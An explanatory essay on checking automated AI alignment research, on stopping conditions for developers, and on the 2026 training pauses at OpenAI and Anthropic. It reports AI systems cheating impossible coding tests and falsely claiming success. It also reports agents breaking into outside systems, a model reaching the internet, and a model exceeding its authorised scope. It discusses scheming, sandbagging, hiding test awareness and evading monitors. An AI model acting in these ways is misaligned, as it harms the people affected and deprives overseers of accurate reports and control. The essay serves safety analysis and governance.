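Another way to check an automated researcher is to give it a problem that somebody has already solved. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not simply have read the answers. The agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors then graded the results.

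The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. They prefer it to narrow, automatically scored tasks, which leave out open-ended research, and to blind peer review, which they consider overloaded and inconsistent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The contrast with Chen and colleagues is still striking because both teams used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did very well when a benchmark scored every attempt, but made little progress when they had to work out for themselves what would answer the question.

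The result is fairly encouraging about people's ability to notice failure, since the graders could tell that the work fell short. But they could compare the work with their own answer, which reviewers of a new argument about a new model will not have.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two related sources of known answers. One is research completed after an agent's training data ends. A developer could give the agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and see whether it continues the work as well as the humans did. The other is work that only specialists can judge. The specialists supply the right answers, and the developer tests which review methods bring non-specialists closest to them.

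Finished projects become less useful as tests as they enter the training data of later models, so a developer needs a steady supply of new ones. More seriously, questions with known answers are all questions that people were able to answer. An agent might be dependable on all of them and still misjudge whether a system more capable than its reviewers is scheming.

### Human reviewers, and the errors they miss

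Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes an AI's errors particularly hard for expert reviewers to find, which limits how far expert review can be trusted on questions without known answers. When people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others. That leaves 28 errors, 8 that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't. Reviewers will correctly say the work is much better, but they now catch only 29% of its errors instead of 80%, and they still miss 20.

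AI agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names it scheming_test.py, so the model being tested can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. Models can also infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

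The quantity of work also makes mistakes harder to catch, because rushed reviewers will check each paper less carefully. Some arguments about superintelligence may rely on concepts that no human can follow, and even a patient reviewer won't find a mistake in those.

Tests of current models give some idea of how often false claims arise. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to the developers' own reports, cited by Bowkis and colleagues. These errors were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

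A developer can test its reviewers in a similar way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests taking analyses that people have already verified and planting errors in them, such as test data leaked into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test or a wrong sign. The share of planted errors that reviewers find directly measures how well they catch those kinds of error, but not how well they catch errors that nobody thought to plant.

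A 2025 proposal would apply the same idea to automated alignment as a whole. Safety researchers would receive faulty research, or a faulty model, without knowing what was wrong with it. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones, even from agents that aren't trying to deceive them. The proposal's author has since said that this specific experiment mostly doesn't work as designed, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more adversarial version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

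A developer learns more from a bad score on such tests than from a good one. Reviewers who miss a planted sign error are not ready to judge a safety assessment, but even those who find every planted error may still miss errors that training has selected for being hard to see.

A good score can also go out of date. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that as automated checking improves, people have less reason to maintain their own skill at checking research. Human auditors can then provide less protection even if the audit budget and the automated monitor stay the same. A developer that tested its reviewers before Agent 1 would need to test them again before Agent 5, using new errors. *Automation collapse* adds that a plan that depends on people checking AI-written arguments should specify in advance who will check them and what standard of evidence they will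 apply.

### Predictions made before the experiment

Writing a prediction down beforehand makes it harder to adjust to fit the result. Chen and colleagues partly applied this idea by requiring each agent to write a short paper before training began, describing its method, motivation, data and training settings. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards, and a monitor checked that the code matched the description. The papers did not have to include a forecast of the score, so an agent could misjudge how well its method would work without leaving any record of the error. Adding a forecast would take almost no extra effort.

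Forecasts test whether researchers understand why a method works, and there is some reason to expect those forecasts to do badly. Pachocki writes that OpenAI works hard to make testable predictions, but that its large training runs are still experiments that sometimes have surprising results. He sees no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. If a developer's forecasts about each new model keep failing, that is also a warning about its safety assessments, which rely on the same understanding.

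A good forecasting record takes longer to become strong evidence. A team whose "95% certain" forecasts come true only 80% of the time would still get ten out of ten right about 11% of the time, compared with about 60% for a team whose 95% was accurate. Ten correct forecasts therefore favour the better team by a factor of between five and six, which is useful but not enough to justify relying heavily on the team's forecasts. The record also has to cover the right kind of forecast. Teams can check hundreds of forecasts about benchmark scores, but they may never find out clearly whether the most important forecast, that Agent N+1 is not scheming, was right.

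Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the alignment failures of one generation of AI systems using only what people knew at the time of the previous one, and checking its predictions against the historical record. Such a model might predict failures for which nobody has built a benchmark. However, it would have few generations to learn from, and the record includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

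### Ten papers and one assumption

An overall safety assessment has to combine all these signals, and how it combines them can matter more than the quality of any single one. Suppose a developer initially assigns a 20% probability to Agent N+1 scheming. The developer's agents then produce ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if Agent N+1 is safe as if it is scheming.

The developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the system is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves those odds, so ten papers reduce them to 1 to 4,096, or a risk of about 0.02%.

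Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, for instance about how to interpret a model's internal activity. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is, the papers tell the developer nothing, because a schemer would produce the same ten results as readily as a safe system. For every 1 chance that a safe system has of producing these results, a schemer has

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

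The ten papers therefore cut the odds by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,024. The new odds are roughly 1 to 40, a risk of about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher than the first answer. (Taking 10% of 20% gives a quick estimate of 2%. The full answer is higher because good results are also slight evidence that the assumption is false, and raise the chance of that from 10% to about 12%.)

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
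|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first five papers, more work of the same kind hardly reduces the risk. One extra result that was also twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, but did not depend on the assumption, would lower the risk from 2.5% to about 1.2%. Research that cut the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would instead lower it to about 0.3%. An agent workforce can easily produce the next ten papers, so a developer may be tempted to collect the evidence that helps least.

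These figures depend on somebody having identified the assumption and quantified it. Bowkis and colleagues expect some shared assumptions to remain unknown, and note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. A developer could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to select a few key papers, but would then be trusting the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as one existing way to map the connections, but these diagrams can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

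Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem for alignment methods. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which techniques might fail, and tentatively found that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. They recommend that researchers often prioritize a technique that fails for different reasons from the others over one that fails less often.

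The advice applies equally to signals, several of which share a weakness. A model that recognises tests can make benchmarks, audits and simulated deployments unreliable all at once. OpenAI and Apollo read Astra's reasoning to find out how often it recognises tests. If a later model suspected tests just as often but stopped writing this in its reasoning, the reported rate would fall and all those test results would look more trustworthy.

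## Setting a stopping condition: the critics' demand, the replies and the drafting choices

A developer could run all these tests and carry on regardless of the results. Since at least 2023, critics of automated alignment have therefore asked developers to state in advance what would make them give up the plan.

The critics start from the uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Lermen (2025), in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, compares the problem to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels can clear a site that is all sand, but they can't get through bedrock. Likewise, no amount of human-level AI labour will solve alignment if it needs ideas beyond what humans can produce. Lermen expects sand over bedrock, so an AI workforce would make fast progress at first, and its developer couldn't tell from that progress how much sand was left. He also thinks researchers are very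 far from knowing how they would recognise a solution.

Nobody has yet used one generation of slightly superhuman AI to make a more capable generation safe, so there is also no track record from which to estimate the chance of success. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) compares the process to a game of telephone, in which flaws in one AI's alignment carry over to the next.

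The critics' third premise is that failure may be irreversible. If a model misbehaves today, its developer can go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that the developer might not have these options if alignment failed in a system far more capable than people, because the system might hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement. If he is right, a stopping condition triggered only by serious harm would be met too late, and the developer would have to stop on weaker evidence than it would like.

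These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that a developer must choose its stopping point in advance. It could instead judge the evidence as it comes in. The case for deciding early depends on how pressure affects that judgement. Suppose Agent N has doubled the speed of alignment research, and its developers think a slightly larger model would multiply it by ten. Every earlier model has been safe, the current agents report no serious problems, and a competitor is three months behind. These are all reasons to go on, but they could be equally true just before a disaster.

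### What critics want developers to say about stopping

Much of the criticism is about whether the plan will work, which is a separate question from whether it has a good stopping condition. Lermen also argues that AI may become superhuman too quickly for anyone to use the period before that, and that it will speed up capabilities research before alignment research. If so, the plan is unlikely to work, but it could still have a good stopping condition.

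Some critics want developers to stop now. Liron Shapira, a technology founder, took this view of OpenAI's Superalignment team in a 2023 opinion piece for The Information, "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". Others want every plan that relies on automated alignment to begin by admitting that it is extremely risky, and want the company behind it to support a global halt until someone can show that superintelligence is safe. Neither demand specifies when a developer should abandon a plan it has already begun.

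Mowshowitz came closer to asking for a condition. He praised OpenAI's readiness to change its approach but wanted it to say more explicitly what would happen if the effort failed: "if you know you don't have a solution, what will you do?" He also reports an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, asked Jan Leike how OpenAI would tell that it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said the team would watch its progress on parts of its research roadmap, how well aligning GPT-5 went, and how quickly the technology developed.

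Leike's answer lists signals, which covers one of the six questions for a failure clause. He doesn't say how badly GPT-5's alignment would have to go, what OpenAI would do in that case, or who would decide. Mowshowitz also thought it would be fatal to judge the project by GPT-5, because OpenAI itself expected the methods that align current models to fail on superintelligence. But he accepted the comparison between progress in capabilities and progress in alignment.

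OpenAI's 2022 plan had a similar gap. For it to succeed, the company would have to do six things:

1. Build an AI research assistant.
2. Use it mainly for alignment, and slow capabilities research when necessary.
3. Evaluate the alignment strategies it proposed.
4. Decide when it was safe to build a more powerful assistant.
5. Use the resulting aligned system to protect the world from unaligned ones.
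6. Work out what kind of future people want, and help to bring it about.

OpenAI explained the first step reasonably well. It said it would use the assistant for alignment but did not say how it would slow capabilities research. It also gave no procedure for the fourth step, where a stopping condition belongs.

The most specific request came from a supporter of automated alignment, in a comment on Lermen's 2025 essay. The commenter expects AI to speed up practical alignment research and thinks companies will automate their research whatever critics say. The commenter therefore argues that "we should force companies to stop at some point in this process", calls for if-then commitments, and suggests a "Responsible Automation Policy" that would slow the move from training a model to using it inside the company.

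### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment links a capability to a precaution. Anthropic (2026) says it built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) on this principle. If a model gained a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Such a commitment becomes a stopping condition if the developer also promises to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

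For automated alignment, a developer might write, "If Agent N+1 can do the work of a senior alignment researcher, it will not join our research workforce until an outside team has tested whether our reviewers can find the flaws in its work." This condition can take effect even if nobody has discovered an alignment failure, so it offers some protection against undetected errors. It offers less protection against a scheming agent, which might sandbag the capability test.

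### Unclear thresholds and gamed targets

Developers have replied that they can't yet know where to put the thresholds. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it understood more. After two and a half years, it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

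This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that crossing a threshold will persuade governments or competitors to act. It matters less for the developer's own decision, because a condition can specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to act when it switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. The burden of those safeguards was reasonable, but a developer will find it much harder to treat an ambiguous result as a crossed threshold if that means pausing for a year.

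A developer that can't yet choose a number can still decide who will set it and by when. For example, it could promise not to start training Agent N+1 until it has published the level of risk at which it would refuse to use that agent. The reply therefore justifies leaving some numbers blank for a while, but not omitting the whole clause.

Another objection is that people game fixed targets. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, gives this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Staff may also satisfy the wording of a requirement while ignoring its purpose, especially if they think it unreasonable, and compliance can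 take time away from more useful safety work.

A developer can weaken the incentive by giving the measurement to people who lose nothing when the result is bad, as drug trials do, and by keeping the test questions from the team whose model is being tested. Removing the threshold would not remove the incentive, since a manager who would avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed can also avoid concluding informally that the model is dangerous. Automatic consequences still have a drawback, because a company may describe its risks more honestly without them. A developer that attaches a heavy penalty to a bad result should therefore expect to pay for independent measurement.

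### Competitors and early warnings

Developers seem most persuaded by the reply that stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead. GovAI describes this as Anthropic's main justification for its new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company cited competition when it abandoned a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

The reply depends on the careful developer being able to use its lead to protect everyone from less careful competitors. Suppose its next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a competitor's system has a 20% chance. If the careful developer stops, the competitor goes ahead and the risk is 20%. If it continues and its system reliably protects everyone from the competitor's, the risk is 10%. But if its system offers no such protection, the world faces both risks, and the total is 1 − 0.9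 × 0.8, or 28%, assuming they are independent.

With these illustrative numbers, continuing is safer only if a safe system has more than about a 44% chance of providing this protection. A developer that appeals to competition needs to describe how its aligned system would protect the world, which OpenAI didn't do in its 2022 plan.

The reply is also more relevant to how long a company should stop than to whether it should stop. A company with a six-month lead can stop for several months and still be ahead. Competitors might follow its example, although defenders of Anthropic's change doubt this. They expect a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous, and they fear that a company that stopped alone then would seem to be raising a false alarm.

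Other proponents place more trust in iteration. A developer releases a system, watches for harm, fixes what it finds, and keeps the means to withdraw the system if the harm is serious. Leike answered Yudkowsky along these lines. The approach has strengths, because developers often learn more from a real problem in a weak model than from an argument about a strong one, and people who write conditions years ahead will miss some important problems.

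Iteration gives an early warning only if weaker systems fail in the same way as stronger ones, and fail visibly. Mowshowitz gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. He expects it to work, if at all, only on models capable enough to follow the procedure but not to get around it. A developer could then see steady improvement over several generations, followed by failure. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw the system that fails, and Lermen doubts that this will always be possible.

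A developer can quite easily combine iteration with a stopping condition by learning from each generation and writing down, before the next one, what it would have to see to stop.

### How to draft a condition

A condition should describe something that people outside the research team can observe, such as how many planted errors the company's reviewers find, rather than whether an agent is misaligned, which they can't observe. It also has to be practical to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read around 100 million words a day. A rule that people must read all the agents' work would stop the research on its first day, so the condition has to rely on samples.

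Another commenter on Lermen's 2025 essay guesses that AI will speed up alignment research at most threefold, because skilled people will spend so much time separating good work from work that only looks good. A developer could record those hours and count it as a failure if, over six months, checking the agents' work took more researcher time than the agents saved.

The level should be a number, and the drafter should check how often chance would produce the wrong result. Suppose reviewers have to find at least 40 of 50 planted errors, and their chance of finding each error is independent of the others. A team that finds 90% of errors in the long run will pass about 99% of the time, a team that finds exactly 80% about 58% of the time, and a team that finds 70% about 8% of the time. A larger sample would distinguish good teams from bad ones more reliably, but it would require writing more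 errors.

The deadline should reflect how quickly the systems change. Lermen calculates from published trends in hardware and algorithms that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements, doubles about every 3.7 months. If a developer tests its safeguards every six months, effective compute will roughly triple between tests. Testing before each new agent starts work may be better than testing at fixed intervals. The condition should also cover late tests, because a developer that may continue until the results arrive has a reason to delay them.

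The people who run the project should not also decide whether it has met its stopping condition. A chief executive can reasonably have the final say on many safety questions, but probably not on one where an unfavourable answer would mean cancelling the company's main product.

A stopping condition needs to specify what the company will stop. "We will pause" could mean that the company stops training larger models, stops using its newest one or only postpones a product launch, and the choice can determine whether the pause reduces risk at all. For automated alignment, the most important activity to pause is the use of Agent N+1 in research, because once it is being used there, it can influence the evidence about itself and its successors.

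An escape clause can undo a carefully drafted stopping condition. When METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested a demanding one. A developer could continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, which is good because it discourages them from using the clause. A looser clause, such as "We may take competitors' actions into account", lacks that deterrent.

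A company can also avoid a stopping condition by rewriting the policy. Banning all changes would be foolish because the field moves so fast, but a developer can promise that changes will apply only to later agents, so that it can't loosen the rules for one that has just failed.

### Two defaults for the same audit

A condition also needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer can continue unless someone shows that the system has failed, or stop unless someone shows that it is safe. These defaults can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

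Suppose there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is unsafe. An audit catches 60% of unsafe agents and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such agents, 200 are unsafe, and the audit catches 120 of them and passes 80. The other 800 are safe, and the audit passes 720 of them and wrongly flags 80. The remaining risk is therefore:

- after a pass, 80 / (80 + 720) = 10%
- after an alarm, 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

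Suppose the developer tolerates a risk of 5%, and Agent N+1 passes. A developer that continues by default goes ahead because the audit found no failure, but one that stops by default holds the agent back because a 10% risk is twice what it tolerates. No result of this audit could satisfy a developer that stops by default, so it needs better evidence.

A second audit of the same quality would be just enough if it were independent of the first, because an agent that passed both would have a 4.7% chance of being unsafe. But if the unsafe agents that pass the first audit also pass the second, the risk stays at 10% or slightly more.

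| Rule | Agents that go ahead, of 1,000 | Unsafe agents among them | Safe agents held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless failure is at least 90% certain | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Continue unless failure is more likely than not | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Stop unless the risk is below 5%, with one audit | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Stop unless the risk is below 5%, with two independent audits | 680 | 32 | 152 |

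The top row is the one to watch for in published plans. A developer that makes the firm-sounding promise to stop "if we find clear evidence of danger" will continue even after this audit raises an alarm if "clear" means 90% certain, so it would be better off not paying for the audit.

The right tolerance depends on how much worse it is to use an unsafe agent than to hold back a safe one. A limit of 5% makes sense if it is 19 times as bad, because the expected losses are then equal when there is a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). If the harm could be permanent and worldwide, a factor of 19 seems low. But delay does more harm if a less careful competitor is close behind, so people who agree about the audit can still disagree about the limit.

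Stopping by default doesn't prevent gaming either. If the developer persuades itself that the initial risk was 10% instead of 20%, a single pass lowers the estimated risk to 4.7% and the agent goes ahead. Whoever sets the initial estimate can therefore decide the outcome before the audit begins, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project set it early.

### The stopping point in the AI 2040 roadmap

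The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040: Plan A* is one of the more detailed proposals for where to stop. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. The roadmap is a supplement for a less fortunate situation, which its authors call Plan C, where a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and its leaders will accept costly delays to reduce the risk. The authors present the roadmap as a very rough draft.

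By default, the company stops increasing its AI's general capability at a point called Min-H, for "minimum handoff". Min-H AI is just capable enough that it could take over AI research and ongoing safety work from humans if it were also aligned. This threshold depends only on capability, so the company stops whether or not it has noticed anything wrong. It then uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and better at safety work, and saves some for the AI to use after the handover.

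Min-H is a compromise. If the company waits longer, its AI can do more safety research in each month of the pause, but more capable AI is also more likely to scheme and harder for humans to oversee. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues for handing over to AI that is only slightly above the minimum capability. AI no more capable than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast, so the company could do a great deal of research without smarter AI.

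Min-H is not yet easy to observe, however. Redwood Research acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which skills a handover requires. One of the roadmap's authors estimates, with 80% confidence, that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100 by then. A company could stop at any point in that range and claim to have followed the roadmap.

The authors do specify what should change the plan:

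- The company should consider stopping earlier if its control measures, the safeguards meant to work even against a scheming AI, will not hold until Min-H.
- It can also stop earlier if it has a large lead, or if its security is so poor that its main rival advances mostly by stealing its work. In that case, slowing down also slows the rival.
- It might go beyond Min-H if it can control smarter AI and the AI's ability is what limits safety research. The authors expect the limit to be how fast humans can understand the work.
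- Signs of scheming, or slow progress on preparing the handover, are reasons for a longer pause. Closer competitors are a reason for a shorter one.
- If the company catches its AI scheming, it should reconsider whether to keep using it, since the argument for using it may no longer hold.

They also plan for the failure of their own research methods, which include testing control measures and studying deliberately misaligned models. If the company knows a method isn't working, it can switch to approaches it has good theoretical reasons to trust, such as keeping the AI's reasoning readable enough that the AI can't scheme unnoticed. If the method has failed but the company thinks it is working, the authors say the company can't update its plan and is in trouble, although other safeguards may still help.

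The roadmap is much better on when to stop than on when to start again. How long the pause can last depends largely on competitors rather than on evidence of safety. The authors accept that the company will sometimes proceed at substantial risk, and they think the most likely result of their plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They list alternatives to a handover, including letting competitors overtake the company while it works only on safety, but they expect chief executives to strongly resist that option. Redwood Research would prefer that developers had to make something like a safety case for each further increase in capability, but considers this unlikely.

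### A weak condition and a strong one

A developer might write the following condition, which resembles many corporate promises:

> We will pause development if our evaluations show unacceptable risks that we cannot adequately mitigate, taking into account the actions of other developers.

A stronger version could look like this:

> We will not use Agent N+1 for research inside the company, or train a more capable model, until we have passed a two-part test. An outside review group will plant 50 errors in finished safety analyses, and our reviewers must find at least 40 within two weeks. The group's own estimate of the risk that Agent N+1 is scheming must also be below 5%. We may attempt the test twice, with new errors each time. If we have not passed within six months, we will end this research programme and carry out our published fallback plan. The group alone decides whether we have passed,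 and it publishes every result within 14 days. These rules apply whatever other developers do, and any change to them applies only from Agent N+2 onwards.

| Question | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | "Unacceptable risks" | Reviewers who miss too many errors, or too high a risk of scheming |
| What signal shows it? | Unnamed evaluations | Planted errors found, and an outside estimate of the risk |
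| What level is decisive? | None given | Fewer than 40 of 50, or 5% and above |
| What action follows? | An undefined pause | No research by Agent N+1 and no larger model; the fallback plan after six months |
| Who decides? | Presumably the company's managers | The outside group |
| Who is told? | Nobody | The public, within 14 days |

Suppose the reviewers find 36 of the 50 errors on both attempts, the company's staff put the risk of scheming at 4%, and a competitor has just announced a more capable model. Under the weak condition, managers could argue in good faith that 4% is acceptable and that the competitor's announcement makes delay more dangerous. They could then continue without breaking their promise. Under the strong condition, Agent N+1 stays out of the research, whatever the managers think of the competitor.

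The limit of two attempts matters because a team that finds only 70% of errors has about a 15% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, but about a 39% chance in six.

The strong condition has weaknesses besides the limits of planted errors. The outside group's estimate of the risk depends partly on its initial estimate, which it can't derive from the audit. The company's board could also repeal the whole policy, because it is voluntary.

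A company that stops may lose its lead. If it isn't willing to take that risk alone, it could make its stopping condition take effect only once three named competitors have adopted the same one. This is more honest than a general escape clause because anyone can check whether the competitors have adopted the condition, but the company has no stopping condition in effect until they do.

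## Pausing: what stops, what continues and what the pauses of 2026 showed

A developer that announces a pause may have stopped any of five things: training larger models, reinforcement learning on its current models, internal use of a model, public release, or the use of AI for research. In Hear This Idea's interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace, a researcher, distinguished between slowing the start of training runs and slowing releases.

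### Matching the pause to the failure

| Failure | Activity to stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| No solution by the deadline | Training larger models | Alignment research with current models |
| Alignment research is too slow | Training larger models, and AI help with capabilities research | AI help with alignment research |
| Suspected sabotage | All internal use of the suspect agent, including for safety research | Work by people and by older, better-understood models |
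| Undetected error | Research by each new agent, for a fixed period after its training | Human study of the new agent |
| Insecure training environment | Reinforcement learning and other runs in which models use tools | Training and tests without tools |
| Likely misuse by customers | Public release | Restricted internal use |

Holding back a release is the kind of pause that protects least against failures of automated alignment, because the agent that might be sabotaging research or misjudging its successor works inside the company. It is also the kind that the public notices most easily.

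Stopping only some uses of AI can change which work finishes first. In the earlier example, capabilities work on a new agent and alignment work would each take humans a year, and automation makes capabilities work five times faster and alignment work twice as fast. If the developer stops using AI only for capabilities work, alignment work takes six months and capabilities work takes twelve. If it stops using AI for both, both take a year.

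Exempting alignment work from a pause is a mistake, however, if the developer suspects its agents of sabotage, because those agents would then spend the pause writing the research that is supposed to show whether they are safe. A plan that exempts safety work should therefore say that the exemption ends if the developer suspects the agents.

An undetected error won't trigger a pause, so pauses need to be scheduled in advance. A fixed wait before each new agent joins the research gives people time to study the agent even when every test looks good.

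### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

The 2026 pause closest to an alignment failure was small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. During that use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and built new evaluations from the failures.

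The larger pauses followed a security incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

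Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, was a second reason for caution. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Many Astra workloads then had to wait until they met stricter security requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

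Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from the smaller runs before it started the large one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs.

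The August announcement also contained a stopping condition, but for single tasks, not for the research programme. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The condition specifies a signal, an action and the people responsible, and it stops the work by default when the evidence is unclear. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

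OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

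OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also covers a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

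In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

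The hold did not cover the whole series. By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which ranks two places below Astra in the company's ordering, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison 2026). He quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that models with the same version number may share some similarities in training data. Whether holding back Astra alone was enough therefore depends partly on whether the fault came from the data or from Astra's greater capability.

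### Anthropic's delays

In mid-August Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But it had disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

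A longer delay followed in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

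Small-scale research continued during the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones.

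The measure most relevant to automated alignment is a 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. This exemption relies on that judgement being right, and a scheming model that passed the check could start on alignment research the same day. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

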